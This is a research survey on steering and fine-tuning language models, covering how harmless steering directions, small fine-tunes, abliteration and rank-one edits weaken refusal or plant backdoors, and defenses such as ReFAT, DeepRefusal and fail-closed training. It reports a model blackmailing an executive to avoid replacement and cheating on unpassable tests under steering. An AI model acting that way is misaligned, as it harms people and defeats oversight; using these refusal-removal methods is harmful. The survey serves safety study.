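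Scores for fluency and format fell as steering strength increased, and they fell soonest for questions about causes and evidence. Each concept therefore has its own range of usable strengths, which may be narrow.

Amplifying units can also damage a model's abilities before its text visibly breaks down. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, amplifying units linked to refusal made a model resist prompts written to get past refusal (jailbreaks), including ones spread over several messages, but lowered its scores on several benchmarks, even for safe inputs.

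### Emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The concepts tested so far affect what a model writes about. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic found directions in the company's Claude Sonnet 4.5 model that also affect what it does when it acts as an agent.

The researchers had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate". For each emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. They then removed the main patterns of variation in emotionally neutral text, to reduce the influence of anything unrelated to emotion. They stress that the resulting directions represent concepts of emotions and do not imply that the model feels anything.

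One test used a fictional company in which the model manages email. It learns from the messages that another system will soon replace it, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues pushed the activations towards or away from an emotion by 5% of their average size and counted how often the model tried blackmail:

| Push | Blackmail rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
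| Towards "desperate" | 72 |
| Away from "desperate" | 0 |
| Towards "calm" | 0 |
| Away from "calm" | 66 |

This test used an earlier version of the model. The final version identified the scenario as a test so often that it did not blackmail anyone, so these rates do not apply to the released model.

The same two directions changed how often the model cheated on seven programming tasks. Each task came with tests that no honest solution could pass, and the model could either admit this or find a trick to pass them. As the push along "desperate" went from −10% to +10% of the average activation size, the cheating rate rose from about 5% to about 70%. Pushing along "calm" over the same range lowered the rate from about 65% to about 10%. In one example of cheating under the "desperate" push, the text showed no sign of desperation, so a reader would not have noticed the steering.

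Pushing towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" also made the model more likely to go along with a user's implausible beliefs. Pushing away from them reduced this but made the replies harsher. The directions affected which of two activities the model said it would prefer, too. Sofroniew and colleagues scored 64 activities on the Elo scale used in chess, and a push along "blissful", at 50% of the average activation size, raised the steered activities by 212 points on average. By the usual Elo formula, that would raise an activity's chance of being chosen over an equally rated rival from 50% to about 77%. A push along "hostile" lowered the scores by 303 points, which would cut the same chance to about 15%.

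The effects depended on the emotion and were not just a result of disturbing the model. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" lowered the blackmail rate, so a general shift towards good or bad feeling cannot explain the results. Steering towards "angry" raised the rate at first, but it peaked at a steering strength of about 2.5%. At higher strengths the model tended to expose the affair to the whole company, which left it nothing to threaten with, so the lower blackmail rate did not reflect better behaviour.

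It is less clear how much these directions affect the model without steering. Across six versions of the scenario, "desperate" was more active on the versions that led to more blackmail, which suggests that it plays some part in the model's normal behaviour. But steering away from a direction can go well beyond removing it, as with overridden neurons, so the 0% result does not show that the model needs this direction to blackmail.

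Steering has controlled many other properties. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* lists sentiment, truthfulness and instruction following among them. But a method that works for one combination of concept, model and steering strength often works poorly for another.

### Harmless directions that weaken refusal

A developer who steers a model towards a writing style expects it to refuse the same requests as before. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) tested whether refusal changes when models are steered with directions that have no intended connection to safety. They first applied 1,000 random directions to each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters while the models responded to the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. Without steering, the models had refused every request.

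With a random direction added, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer 4.6% of the time and Qwen2.5 7B 3.8% of the time. Llama's rate was 13% for fraud and deception but only 0.1% for sexual content. The judge model counted nonsense as safe, so garbled replies did not inflate these figures. For Llama, Korznikov and colleagues chose a steering strength that lowered its MMLU score by less than 1%.

These pushes were 50–75% of the average activation size, compared with 5% in the blackmail test. The comparison is rough because the models and layers differ, but it suggests that a direction found for a specific purpose needs a much smaller push than a random one. In Falcon3 7B, even stronger pushes made harmful answers less likely because the model's text stopped making sense.

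Korznikov and colleagues then steered Llama with 1,000 sparse autoencoder units, which also produced harmful answers 4.6% of the time. 817 of the units made the model answer at least one request it had refused, and 353 did so for at least five. The most effective units had labels such as "brand identity" and "providing a list of options". A unit for Portuguese made the model write in Portuguese, as intended, but also made it answer a request it had previously refused.

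Nobody could have picked out these units from their labels. Testing them on a few harmful requests would not have been enough either, because a unit that broke refusal on one request often had no effect on others. In a small demonstration, steering with the "brand identity" unit also made a model answer two harmful requests through a public steering service at its default settings. Such a service lets users change activations without having the model's weights.

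Developers seldom steer with random directions, so *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) tested a standard method for finding steering directions on six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The method uses multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows a trait, such as self-awareness or openness, and the other shows its opposite. The direction for the trait is the average activation for the answers that show it minus the average for the answers that show its opposite.

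In one extreme case, steering the Qwen model with 14 billion parameters towards self-awareness raised attack success on JailbreakBench from 4% to 42%. When the researchers also added a simple attack to the prompt, the rate reached 80%. Without an attack in the prompt, steering typically changed the rate by less than 15 percentage points. With a simple attack, such as telling the model not to apologise or to begin with a set phrase, the increase often exceeded 30 points.

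Steering towards some traits made the models safer by this measure. Steering towards cooperation with other AI systems lowered attack success, as did steering towards opposition to LGBTQ rights, though the latter also sharply increased over-refusal in the Qwen models. Across all models and traits, changes in attack success ranged from a fall of 50 points to a rise of 57.

A developer's steering can also help outside attackers who only type prompts. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) made two steering directions from harmless data and tested them on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One direction was meant to reduce over-refusal, and the other to make models reply in JSON, a standard format for structured data.

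Steering Llama 3 with the compliance direction raised its attack success rate on 400 HarmBench requests from 2% to 38.5%, even with no attack added. The benefit was small, as refusals of harmless requests fell only from two in 100 to none. Steering Llama 2 with the JSON direction raised its attack success rate from 0% to 11.5% and its share of valid JSON replies on a separate test from 61% to 74%.

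Xiong and colleagues then used an automated attack that rewrites each request until the model complies. On Llama 2, the attack succeeded 77% of the time without steering, about 89% with the JSON direction and 95% with the compliance direction. The attack had no access to the steering or the model's activations.

### How much does overlap with the refusal direction explain?

The simplest explanation is that these directions partly point away from refusal. Suppose u is the refusal direction, with length 1, and v is the steering direction. Adding αv to an activation changes its component along u by α(v · u). If α is positive and v · u is negative, this weakens the refusal signal, even if v was chosen for another purpose.

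The compliance direction in *Steering Externalities* fits this explanation because of how it was built. Xiong and colleagues paired harmless instructions with refusing and complying openings, found the direction that separated them, and reversed it so that it pointed away from refusal. The direction was therefore related to safety even though the training data was harmless.

Li and colleagues compared each trait direction's cosine similarity to the refusal direction with its effect on attack success. They used the attack that asks for a set opening phrase, which showed the clearest effects. In five of the six models, the similarity accounted for at least 85% of the variation in this effect between directions. Attack success rose with directions that pointed away from refusal and fell with those that pointed towards it. In the smallest Qwen model, the similarity accounted for only 2% of the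 variation.

This strong correlation does not mean that the overlap causes 85% of the damage. To test the cause, Li and colleagues projected the refusal direction out of each steering direction before adding it. If the overlap were the whole cause, the edited directions would leave attack success unchanged, but the average change shrank by only 11–25%, depending on the model. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen under the set-phrase attack, the average change fell from 20.6 to 17.4 percentage points.

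A steering direction's overlap with u can predict well how much it weakens refusal, even if the overlap causes little of the weakening. Suppose one steering direction lowers a refusal score by 1 through u and by 4 through other directions that also support refusal, while a second lowers it by 2 and 8 respectively. The overlap with u perfectly predicts the total drops of 5 and 10, but removing it prevents only a fifth of each drop. Li and colleagues suggest that something like this happens, since models have several refusal directions. They add that later layers may change the refusal signal again even if the edited direction is at right angles to u where it enters the model.

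Overlap with the refusal direction explains even less for the random directions and the autoencoder units. Korznikov and colleagues found that the harmful units had almost no cosine similarity with a known refusal direction. The residual stream in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions, so a random direction typically has a similarity of about 1/64 with any given direction. Even a push along a random direction of 75% of the average activation size would therefore move the activations along the refusal direction by only about 1% of that size.

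Another result from Korznikov and colleagues suggests that the successful random directions have something in common. They averaged 20 directions that had each broken refusal on the same request. The average also broke refusal on other requests, on average about four times as often as a random direction, although the gain varied greatly between models. Averaging would have this effect if each direction contained a small shared part. For example, each might have a similarity of 0.03 with some direction that weakens refusal, with the rest unrelated. Averaging 20 of them would keep the shared part but shrink the rest to about 22% of its size, so the similarity would rise to about 0.13 once the average was scaled back to length 1. The shared part could come from refusal directions other than the one the researchers checked, but they have not identified it.

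The JSON direction points to another possible cause. A model writes a reply one token at a time, so the probability of a whole reply is

P(reply) = P(opening) × P(rest, given the opening)

A refusal usually starts with words such as "I'm sorry", while a JSON reply starts with a bracket. Steering towards JSON makes the refusal opening less likely, and once a reply has begun another way, the model tends to continue it. Xiong and colleagues found that steering changed the predictions most at the first few tokens, which fits this explanation, but they did not isolate the opening as the cause. They also report that steering moved many harmful prompts into the region of harmless ones on a two-dimensional map of the activations. Such maps distort distances, so they are weak evidence by themselves.

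### Can removing the overlap restore safety?

Li and colleagues found that removing one direction from a steering vector leaves most of the damage in place. A developer could instead take safety into account when making the vector. Xiong and colleagues tried this by adding harmful prompts to the harmless data they used to calculate the compliance direction. In early tests, the new direction weakened refusal less and kept the benefit on harmless requests.

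In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé tried to steer four models to answer harmless requests that look dangerous, such as how to make a prop knife for a play, without making them answer harmful ones. One of their methods calculates a false-refusal direction from harmless requests that look dangerous and a true-refusal direction from harmful ones. It removes the part of the first direction that overlaps with the second, then projects the remainder out of the model's activations.

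The table shows percentages before and after steering. The first column gives the share of harmless but dangerous-looking requests that the models answered. The other two give the share of replies to harmful requests that Llama Guard 2 judged safe, with and without jailbreak text in front of the request.

| Model | Harmless requests answered | Safe replies, plain request | Safe replies, with jailbreak text |
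|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 84 → 93 | 97 → 94 | 55 → 30 |
| Qwen 7B | 84 → 91 | 88 → 93 | 60 → 48 |
| Llama 3B | 68 → 96 | 95 → 96 | 92 → 83 |
| Gemma 2B | 63 → 72 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 50 |

The method preserved safety almost completely on plain harmful requests, but safety fell by 9 to 25 percentage points when the requests included jailbreak text. On the same jailbreak test, steering with a simple difference in means, calculated with examples of correct refusals included, lowered safety by 15 to 28 points. Removing the overlap therefore reduced the loss by only 3 to 6 points per model, and some of that reduction may come from other differences between the two methods.

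Part of this loss may be hard to avoid. Jailbreak text often makes a harmful request look innocent, for example by presenting it as fiction. A model steered to be less suspicious of requests like the one about the prop knife may also be less suspicious of these disguised requests. A developer who tested only plain harmful requests would have seen safety fall in just one of the four models, by 3 points.

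## Can fine-tuning or a small weight edit redirect a compact feature?

Steering ends when the host stops changing the activations, but fine-tuning and weight edits stay in the model. They can remove refusal, tie a behaviour to a trigger, or make a model misbehave on subjects absent from its new training data. In several experiments, part of the change depended on a few features that steering can also control. But training alters many weights at once, so a feature that changed during training did not necessarily cause the new behaviour.

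### How little training undoes refusal

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), ten training examples were enough to undo refusal in GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2. The examples contained nothing harmful and only taught the model to act as an assistant that always obeys. Customers could do this to GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Training on ordinary public datasets also weakened refusal, but less.

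Later work found large effects from ordinary data as well. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) fine-tuned models on just 100 harmless examples and tested whether the damage came from examples whose gradients conflict with safety. In one condition, avoiding the examples with the most conflict lowered the attack success rate from 83.0% to 54.2%. But the rate stayed above 52% in every condition, so choosing examples this way did not prevent the damage.

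*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) tracked the weights of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as it trained on 5,000 ordinary instructions. The weights kept drifting along directions linked to unsafe behaviour while a safety score fell from about 5.0 to below 1.0. The two changes happened together, but this doesn't show that the drift caused the loss of safety.

### Did the refusal direction shrink, rotate or get bypassed?

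Suppose the average activations on harmful and harmless requests differ by (10, 0) before fine-tuning. If the difference afterwards is (3, 0), the refusal signal has shrunk but still points the same way. If it is (6, 8), the signal is as long as before but has rotated, and its cosine similarity to the original is 0.6. The difference could also stay at (10, 0) while later layers no longer turn it into a refusal, in which case training has bypassed the signal.

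*RefusalGuard* (2026) measures shrinking and rotation separately. It warns that rotation alone is an incomplete measure, because fine-tuning can also push activations to the edge of the region that produces refusal, where a small disturbance is enough to move them out.

Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, found that the refusal direction rotated in all three models they studied, a Llama 2, a Llama 3 and a Qwen2. They trained each model on reasoning problems and general conversation, recalculated the direction during training, and compared it with the original. It moved most during the first of ten passes through the data, and it moved a lot in the layers near the output.

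To test whether this mattered, they added a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = task loss + α × Σ |r · x − r · x₀|

Here r is the original refusal direction, x is an activation in the model being trained, and x₀ is the same activation before training. With α at 0.1 or 0.2, the direction rotated less and the model kept more of its safety, with no drop in task performance. Values of 1 or 2 preserved more safety, but the model learned the task less well. These results are better evidence of a causal role than the rotation alone. But a penalty can protect safety just by limiting how much training changes the model, and testing an equally strong penalty along a random direction would show how much of the benefit depends on r.

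*No Two Devils Alike* (2024) compared two kinds of harmful fine-tuning and found evidence of a bypass. Both kinds suppressed the wording of refusals in the upper layers. Training on openly harmful examples also disrupted the signal that a request is harmful as it passed through the model, but training the model to adopt an obedient identity did not. This fits the earlier evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately.

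### Changing one fact or adding a trigger

Fine-tuning lets the training algorithm decide which weights to change. Knowledge editing changes chosen matrices directly, for example to make a model name a different city as a country's capital. The simplest version treats a feed-forward matrix W as a lookup table. When the text mentions the country, the matrix receives an input k and returns Wk, which carries information about the country. To make it return v instead, the edit is

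W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (k · k)

Multiplying W′ by k gives Wk + (v − Wk) = v, as intended. The added matrix has rank one, so it can only add multiples of a single vector, v − Wk, to the output. For another input q, the multiple is (k · q)/(k · k). If k = (2, 0) and q = (1, 3), the multiple is 2/4, so the output for q changes by half as much as the output for k. The output for an input at right angles to k doesn't change.

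Under this formula, the edit also changes other facts whose inputs overlap with k, and superposition makes some overlap likely. Practical methods adjust the formula to protect common inputs, but testing only the edited fact would miss any damage to other facts.

A rank-one edit works like a steering vector that depends on the input, adding v − Wk only to the extent that k is present. Abliteration also changes each matrix by rank one, but it removes a direction from every output, whatever the input. If k represents a rare phrase, the edit can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. When k represents a whole concept, many texts could trigger the behaviour even if they share no words.

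Most earlier backdoor attacks on language models poisoned the training data. *BadEdit* (2024) uses model editing instead, arguing that poisoning is impractical for large models because the attacker needs all the training data and a lot of computing power. *MEGen* (2024) also edits the model, using only a small batch of poisoned examples and a trigger adapted to the task. Ordinary benchmarks are unlikely to reveal such edits because they do not contain the trigger.

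Backdoors that come from poisoned training data can be compact too. Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, studied models that switch to toxic language when the input contains a trigger. The backdoor depended most on the early feed-forward blocks and the embeddings. Lamparth and Reuel replaced such blocks with low-rank matrices that kept only the main patterns in the blocks' outputs, and they could remove, insert or modify the backdoor by adjusting these matrices. This is stronger evidence of the blocks' role in the backdoor than finding that some activations differ when the trigger is present.

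### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 answers to coding requests. The answers contained security flaws but did not mention them. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, report a rate of roughly 20% of responses for GPT-4o and about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1.

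An emergently misaligned model gives harmful answers to ordinary questions, while a model that has lost refusal answers harmful requests. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) therefore measures the two problems separately. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) also tested their misaligned models on a standard set of harmful requests and saw no strong effect.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on insecure code or on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. To find the features involved in the misalignment, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million units to compare activations on 44 test questions before and after training. They then steered the original model with each of the 1,000 units whose activity had risen the most, and kept the ten that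 caused the most misalignment while leaving no more than 10% of replies incoherent.

OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) calls the most effective unit the "toxic persona" feature because it responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. A persona here is a consistent character that the model can imitate. Adding the feature's direction made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers. Steering away from it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned, almost eliminating misalignment in the one trained on insecure code but reducing it less completely in the one trained on bad legal advice.

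Wang and colleagues also found a reason why training might strengthen this feature. Steering the original model towards it lowered the training loss on every bad-advice dataset and raised it on almost all the good-advice ones. Strengthening one existing feature is therefore a quick way to make thousands of bad answers more likely, but it also affects answers on other subjects. The feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, but misaligned answers to the test questions did not appear until 25% was bad for health advice and 75% for code.

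Fine-tuning also weakens useful features. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the units whose activity fell the most after fine-tuning. Restoring one of them, which is normally active at the start of an assistant's reply, brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in every misaligned model. Many of the units that could restore good behaviour caused little misalignment when suppressed in the original model.

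### How easily more training reverses it

A little more fine-tuning seems to undo emergent misalignment. When OpenAI took a model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code, its misalignment score fell to 0% after 120 examples. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, fine-tuning on correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned after 35 training steps.

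The recovery may not have undone all of the earlier training. After training on the health advice, the model's toxic persona feature was less active but had not returned to its original level. The model was also more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on an unrelated subject mainly stops the misbehaviour from spreading.

Rao and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples seemed enough to realign the model, and it then resisted the second round of risky training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, most of the rapid realignment disappeared, and they could misalign the model again. The effect of a superficial property of the examples can therefore look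 like a change in the model's values. This does not refute OpenAI's result, which comes from a different model and different data.

### Do misaligned models share a direction?

If different kinds of bad training all strengthened the same direction, one repair might work for all of them. Wang and colleagues describe a 2025 study that supports this possibility, in which Soligo and colleagues calculated a direction from the difference in means between misaligned and aligned answers. Adding this direction made an aligned model misaligned, and removing it made many different misaligned models more aligned. Directions from models trained on different datasets mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8.

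The similarity depended on the datasets. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared directions from copies of an Olmo model trained on different datasets. The directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had an average similarity of 0.77, but those from bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. The format of the training data explains part of the gap. In a Qwen model, rewriting the medical advice as code produced a direction with a similarity of 0.46 to the original.

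Drake and Eberstadt point out that raw similarities can exaggerate how much two directions share, because activations in general vary much more along some directions than others. After they corrected for this, the similarity between the directions for risky financial advice and extreme sports fell from 0.57 to 0.04. The largest of the six corrected similarities was 0.27, between the directions for insecure code and medical advice.

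Both groups also tested the directions by changing the models. The table gives the percentage of replies that were coherent and misaligned.

| Change to the activations | Unchanged | Changed | Random direction instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, medical advice: remove its own direction | 21.4 | 9.8 | about 22 |
| Qwen2.5, not misaligned: add a direction from another version | 0.55 | 3.55 | 0.90 |
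| Olmo, medical advice: remove its own direction | 4.48 | 1.30 | – |
| Olmo, medical advice: remove the insecure-code direction | 4.48 | 15.28 | – |

Removing each model's own direction cut misalignment by more than half, so the direction clearly helped control the behaviour, but it did not account for all of it. Using a direction from the wrong model could make things much worse. The transplanted direction also had a small effect, averaging 2.83% over three training runs, compared with about 1.1% for random directions.

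Li and colleagues dispute the persona explanation too. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, fine-tuning made the models more misaligned on prompts whose activations in the original model were closer to those of the training data. The average rank correlation between distance from the training data and misalignment was −0.73, where −1 would mean that misalignment always fell as distance increased. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise predicted misalignment on individual questions from activations recorded before fine-tuning.

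When Li and colleagues told models to act evil without fine-tuning them, they found no consistent correlation of this kind. This counts against the idea that fine-tuning switches a model to an evil character on every subject. But the same correlation would appear if a model took on that character more strongly when a prompt resembled its training data.

### Separating a cause from a summary

Fine-tuning changes many weights, and researchers can always calculate the average difference in activations between misaligned and aligned answers afterwards. That difference may only summarise the combined effect of many changes. Adding or removing it in the finished model shows whether it can control misaligned behaviour, but not whether training produced the misalignment by strengthening it.

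Comparing harmful training with similar harmless training helps to rule out changes that any fine-tuning would cause. Drake and Eberstadt trained 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat models on either insecure or secure code. All the models moved back towards the version without chat training by a similar amount, so this drift could not explain why only some became misaligned. Activations moved towards the misalignment direction only in models trained on insecure code with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA uses less compute than full fine-tuning because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a low-rank matrix added to each chosen weight matrix.

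Misalignment spread more when LoRA's added matrices had a lower rank, which limits the changes they can make. At rank 1, 10.4% of replies to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 1.3% at rank 64. Full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, gave about 0.3% when the same training data was used. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small update has too little capacity to learn insecure coding by itself, so it strengthens an existing feature instead.

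Full fine-tuning can still be unsafe, since using it to train on bad medical advice produced about 22% misaligned replies. Rank also had no such effect in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions, where training on insecure code caused little misalignment at any rank.

The most direct test is to interfere with the feature during training. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, did this with Llama 3.1 8B. They first identified 20 autoencoder units that could both cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in a misaligned one. They then trained the original model on bad advice again, with a penalty whenever one of these units moved in the harmful direction. For a unit that training would normally strengthen, the penalty was

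λ × max(0, z − z₀)²

where z is the unit's activity in the model being trained, z₀ is its activity in the original model, and λ sets the strength.

The penalty reduced emergent misalignment by an average of 93% across six subjects, while the models still learned to give the bad advice they were trained on. Incoherent replies rose by 2.7 percentage points. Penalising random units, or the units whose activity had changed the most, reduced misalignment less or not at all. This comparison shows that a short training run normally produces misalignment partly through these particular units, so it is better evidence than the others that the units help cause misalignment rather than just reflect it.

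Steering a model away from misalignment during training can make it more misaligned. When Drake and Eberstadt trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on bad medical advice while pushing its activations away from the misalignment direction, misaligned replies rose from 24.2% to 49.7%. With random directions of the same size, the rate was 15.5–19.4%. The increase probably occurred because training compensated for the push. If a feature strength of 5 works best for the task and steering subtracts 4, the weights must produce 9, and all 9 remain when the steering stops. The *BLOCK-EM* penalty avoids this problem because it discourages the model from strengthening the feature.

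Pushing the model towards the misalignment direction during training on insecure code did not produce broad misalignment either. So a direction that can cause misalignment in a finished model is not always enough to cause it during training.

When Ustaomeroglu and Qu blocked the 20 units but trained for more passes through the data, misalignment gradually returned, even with a strong penalty. It also returned when they froze all the layers after the one with the blocked units, so changes to those later layers were not needed to get around the penalty. A new search found other units in the same layer that could control the behaviour, and blocking these as well kept misalignment lower. The original units had carried much of the change in a short run, but with longer training the model could produce the same behaviour in other ways.

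## Can a model be trained to refuse when its refusal direction is gone?

When Ustaomeroglu and Qu blocked the units behind emergent misalignment, longer training brought the behaviour back by other routes. A defender can use the same tendency to protect refusal. If the defender removes the refusal direction during training but still trains the model to refuse, the model has to learn another way of refusing. It should then still refuse if an attacker later removes the direction.

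### Removing the direction during training

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) proposed a method of this kind, called ReFAT, in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*. They first looked at four text-only attacks on three open models. All four moved the activations of harmful requests away from the refusal direction, and the attacks mostly stopped working when the researchers reset the component along that direction to its usual value. A developer can therefore imitate many attacks during training by removing the direction, which takes far less computing than searching for new attacks as the model changes.

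ReFAT trains on about 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless ones paired with helpful answers. Every four training steps, it recalculates the refusal direction from 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts, because the direction moves as the weights change. It then removes the direction from the activations on harmful requests with probability p, which Yu and colleagues set to 0.5. The training loss is

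loss = −p log P(refusal | harmful request, direction removed) − (1 − p) log P(refusal | harmful request) − log P(answer | harmless request)

The first term trains the model to refuse when the direction is removed, the second maintains refusal when the direction is intact, and the third preserves helpfulness. After training, the model runs with the direction left in place.

The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers, as a percentage averaged over three judge models. The first three columns give the rates with the refusal direction removed.

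| Model | Original | Ordinary refusal training | ReFAT | ReFAT, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 53.3 | 50.8 | 10.4 | 7.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.6 | 70.0 | 21.1 | 5.8 |
| Gemma 7B | 92.8 | 44.2 | 18.8 | 5.2 |

Ordinary refusal training used the same data but never removed the direction. It barely helped Llama, so nearly all of Llama's gain came from removing the direction during training. In Gemma, refusal training alone halved the attack success rate. Removing the direction after training raised the rate of harmful answers by only about 3 percentage points in the ReFAT version of Llama, compared with about 14 or 15 points in the other two versions. MMLU scores changed by less than one point.

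Some adversarial suffixes still got past ReFAT, including ones that made the model answer in Italian or in very informal English. Yu and colleagues calculated the refusal direction from prompts in standard English, and suggest using more varied prompts.

### Removing it at random layers and tokens

DeepRefusal, a method by Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, removes the direction from random places. It calculates one refusal direction u before training and keeps it fixed. During training, it selects each layer with probability 0.5, then each token within the selected layers with probability 0.5. The activation at a given layer and token becomes

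h′ = h − QM(h · u)u

where Q is 1 if the method selected the layer, M is 1 if it selected the token, and both are otherwise 0. About a quarter of the activations lose the direction each time, in a changing pattern that is meant to make the model rebuild its refusal at any depth. Some training examples also begin the reply with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer and require the model to refuse from there.

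After the training, removing a recalculated refusal direction from Llama 3 8B succeeded on 0.2% of harmful requests, down from 92.5% before it. In Gemma 7B, the rate fell from 78.9% to zero. In Llama 2 7B, removing the original direction no longer worked at all, but removing a recalculated one still succeeded 36.9% of the time. Part of the model's refusal had evidently moved to a new direction, which an attacker could find by repeating the original calculation.

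Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, argue that ReFAT, DeepRefusal and similar training methods protect against one estimate of the refusal direction, but that an attacker can make another from different prompts, layers or tokens.

In tests on Llama 3 8B, removing the direction at more layers and tokens made the attack less successful but increased over-refusal. When layers and tokens were selected for removal with probability 0.3, the attack succeeded 73.5% of the time. This fell to 3.3% at a probability of 0.5 and to zero at 0.7. Over-refusal rose from 20.0% with no removal to 28.5% at 0.5, 40.5% at 0.7 and 49.5% when the method removed the direction everywhere.

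Xie and colleagues also tried recalculating the direction during training, as ReFAT does, and the attack succeeded 75.8% of the time. They found the recalculated directions were unstable and often failed to control refusal. This seems to contradict the ReFAT results, but something else may have gone wrong in that run. Attacks that supplied the start of a harmful reply also succeeded 76.2% of the time against the same version, although the other part of the training should have prevented this.

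A later method had a smaller effect against a tougher attack. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) abliterated versions of Llama 3.1 8B that two other methods had protected against harmful fine-tuning. The attack succeeded on 73–96% of requests against one method and 26–62% against the other, depending on the test set. Their own method, abliteration-resistant tuning, adds simulated abliteration to training against harmful fine-tuning, and it reduced attack success by 10–20%. They counted an attack on a request as successful if any of up to 96 different edits worked, whereas the tests of ReFAT and DeepRefusal gave the attacker fewer attempts.

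### Fail-open and fail-closed

An electric lock is fail-open if it opens when the power goes out and fail-closed if it stays locked. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) describe current models as fail-open because a model can have several refusal directions and still comply when it loses one. A fail-closed model would keep refusing as long as any of its refusal features worked.

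Suppose a model has three refusal features, and an attack suppresses each one independently with probability 0.5. All three survive with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, so a model that needs all three fails to refuse 87.5% of the time. If any one feature is enough, the model fails only when the attack suppresses all three, which happens 12.5% of the time.

The second model is much safer only because the failures are independent. If every attack suppressed either all three features or none, both models would fail 50% of the time. In a less extreme case, a quarter of attacks might suppress all three features together, while the rest suppress each one independently with probability 1/3. Each feature would still fail half the time, but the chance of losing all three would be 0.25 + 0.75 × 1/27, or about 28%, more than twice the 12.5% for independent failures.

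The same problem affects combinations of whole safety methods. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example in which several methods together have a one in ten billion chance of failing, but only if their failures are independent.

### Building one refusal direction after another

Coalson and Hong's training method tries to create this kind of redundancy in repeated rounds:

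1. Find a direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing. The search starts from the difference in means and improves it with the gradient method of Wollschläger and colleagues. It rejects any direction that is just a combination of earlier ones.
2. Add this direction to the list, and remove every direction on the list from the activations on harmful requests, at all layers and tokens.
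3. Train the model to refuse those requests anyway, while keeping its answers to harmless requests close to the original model's.
4. Search the retrained model for a new direction and repeat, for ten rounds in the main experiments.

The directions on the list don't have to be at right angles, so removing them one after another can put an earlier one back. For example, if h = (5, 5, 2), r₁ = (1, 0, 0) and r₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), removing r₁ from h leaves (0, 5, 2). This has a component of 4 along r₂, so removing r₂ leaves (−2.4, 1.8, 2), which again has a component along r₁ (−2.4).

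To avoid this, Coalson and Hong calculate a set of directions of length 1, at right angles to each other, that span the same space as the list. With these as the columns of a matrix Q, the removal is

h′ = h − QQᵀh

In the example, the columns of Q can be (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Then QQᵀh is (5, 5, 0), and subtracting it from h leaves (0, 0, 2), which has no component along r₁ or r₂.

Each round of training combines two losses. For a harmful request x and a refusal y made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the safety loss is

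L_safe = −Σ log P(yₜ | x, earlier tokens of y, directions removed)

It is low when the model gives each token of the refusal a high probability despite the missing directions. For harmless requests, where nothing is removed, the utility loss is

L_util = Σ KL(P₀ ‖ P)

where P₀ and P are the original and current models' probabilities for the next token, and the sum runs over the tokens of the answer. This loss grows as the new model's predictions move away from the original's. The total is L_safe + λL_util, with λ set to 1. When λ was zero in tests on Gemma 2 2B, the model answered only 40.8% of harmless prompts.

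The training data had 5,000 harmful requests, 4,500 ordinary ones and 200 harmless ones that look dangerous. The original model wrote nearly all the replies. Refusals written by a different model worked less well, possibly because the model being trained learned the other model's style.

### Results against prompt attacks

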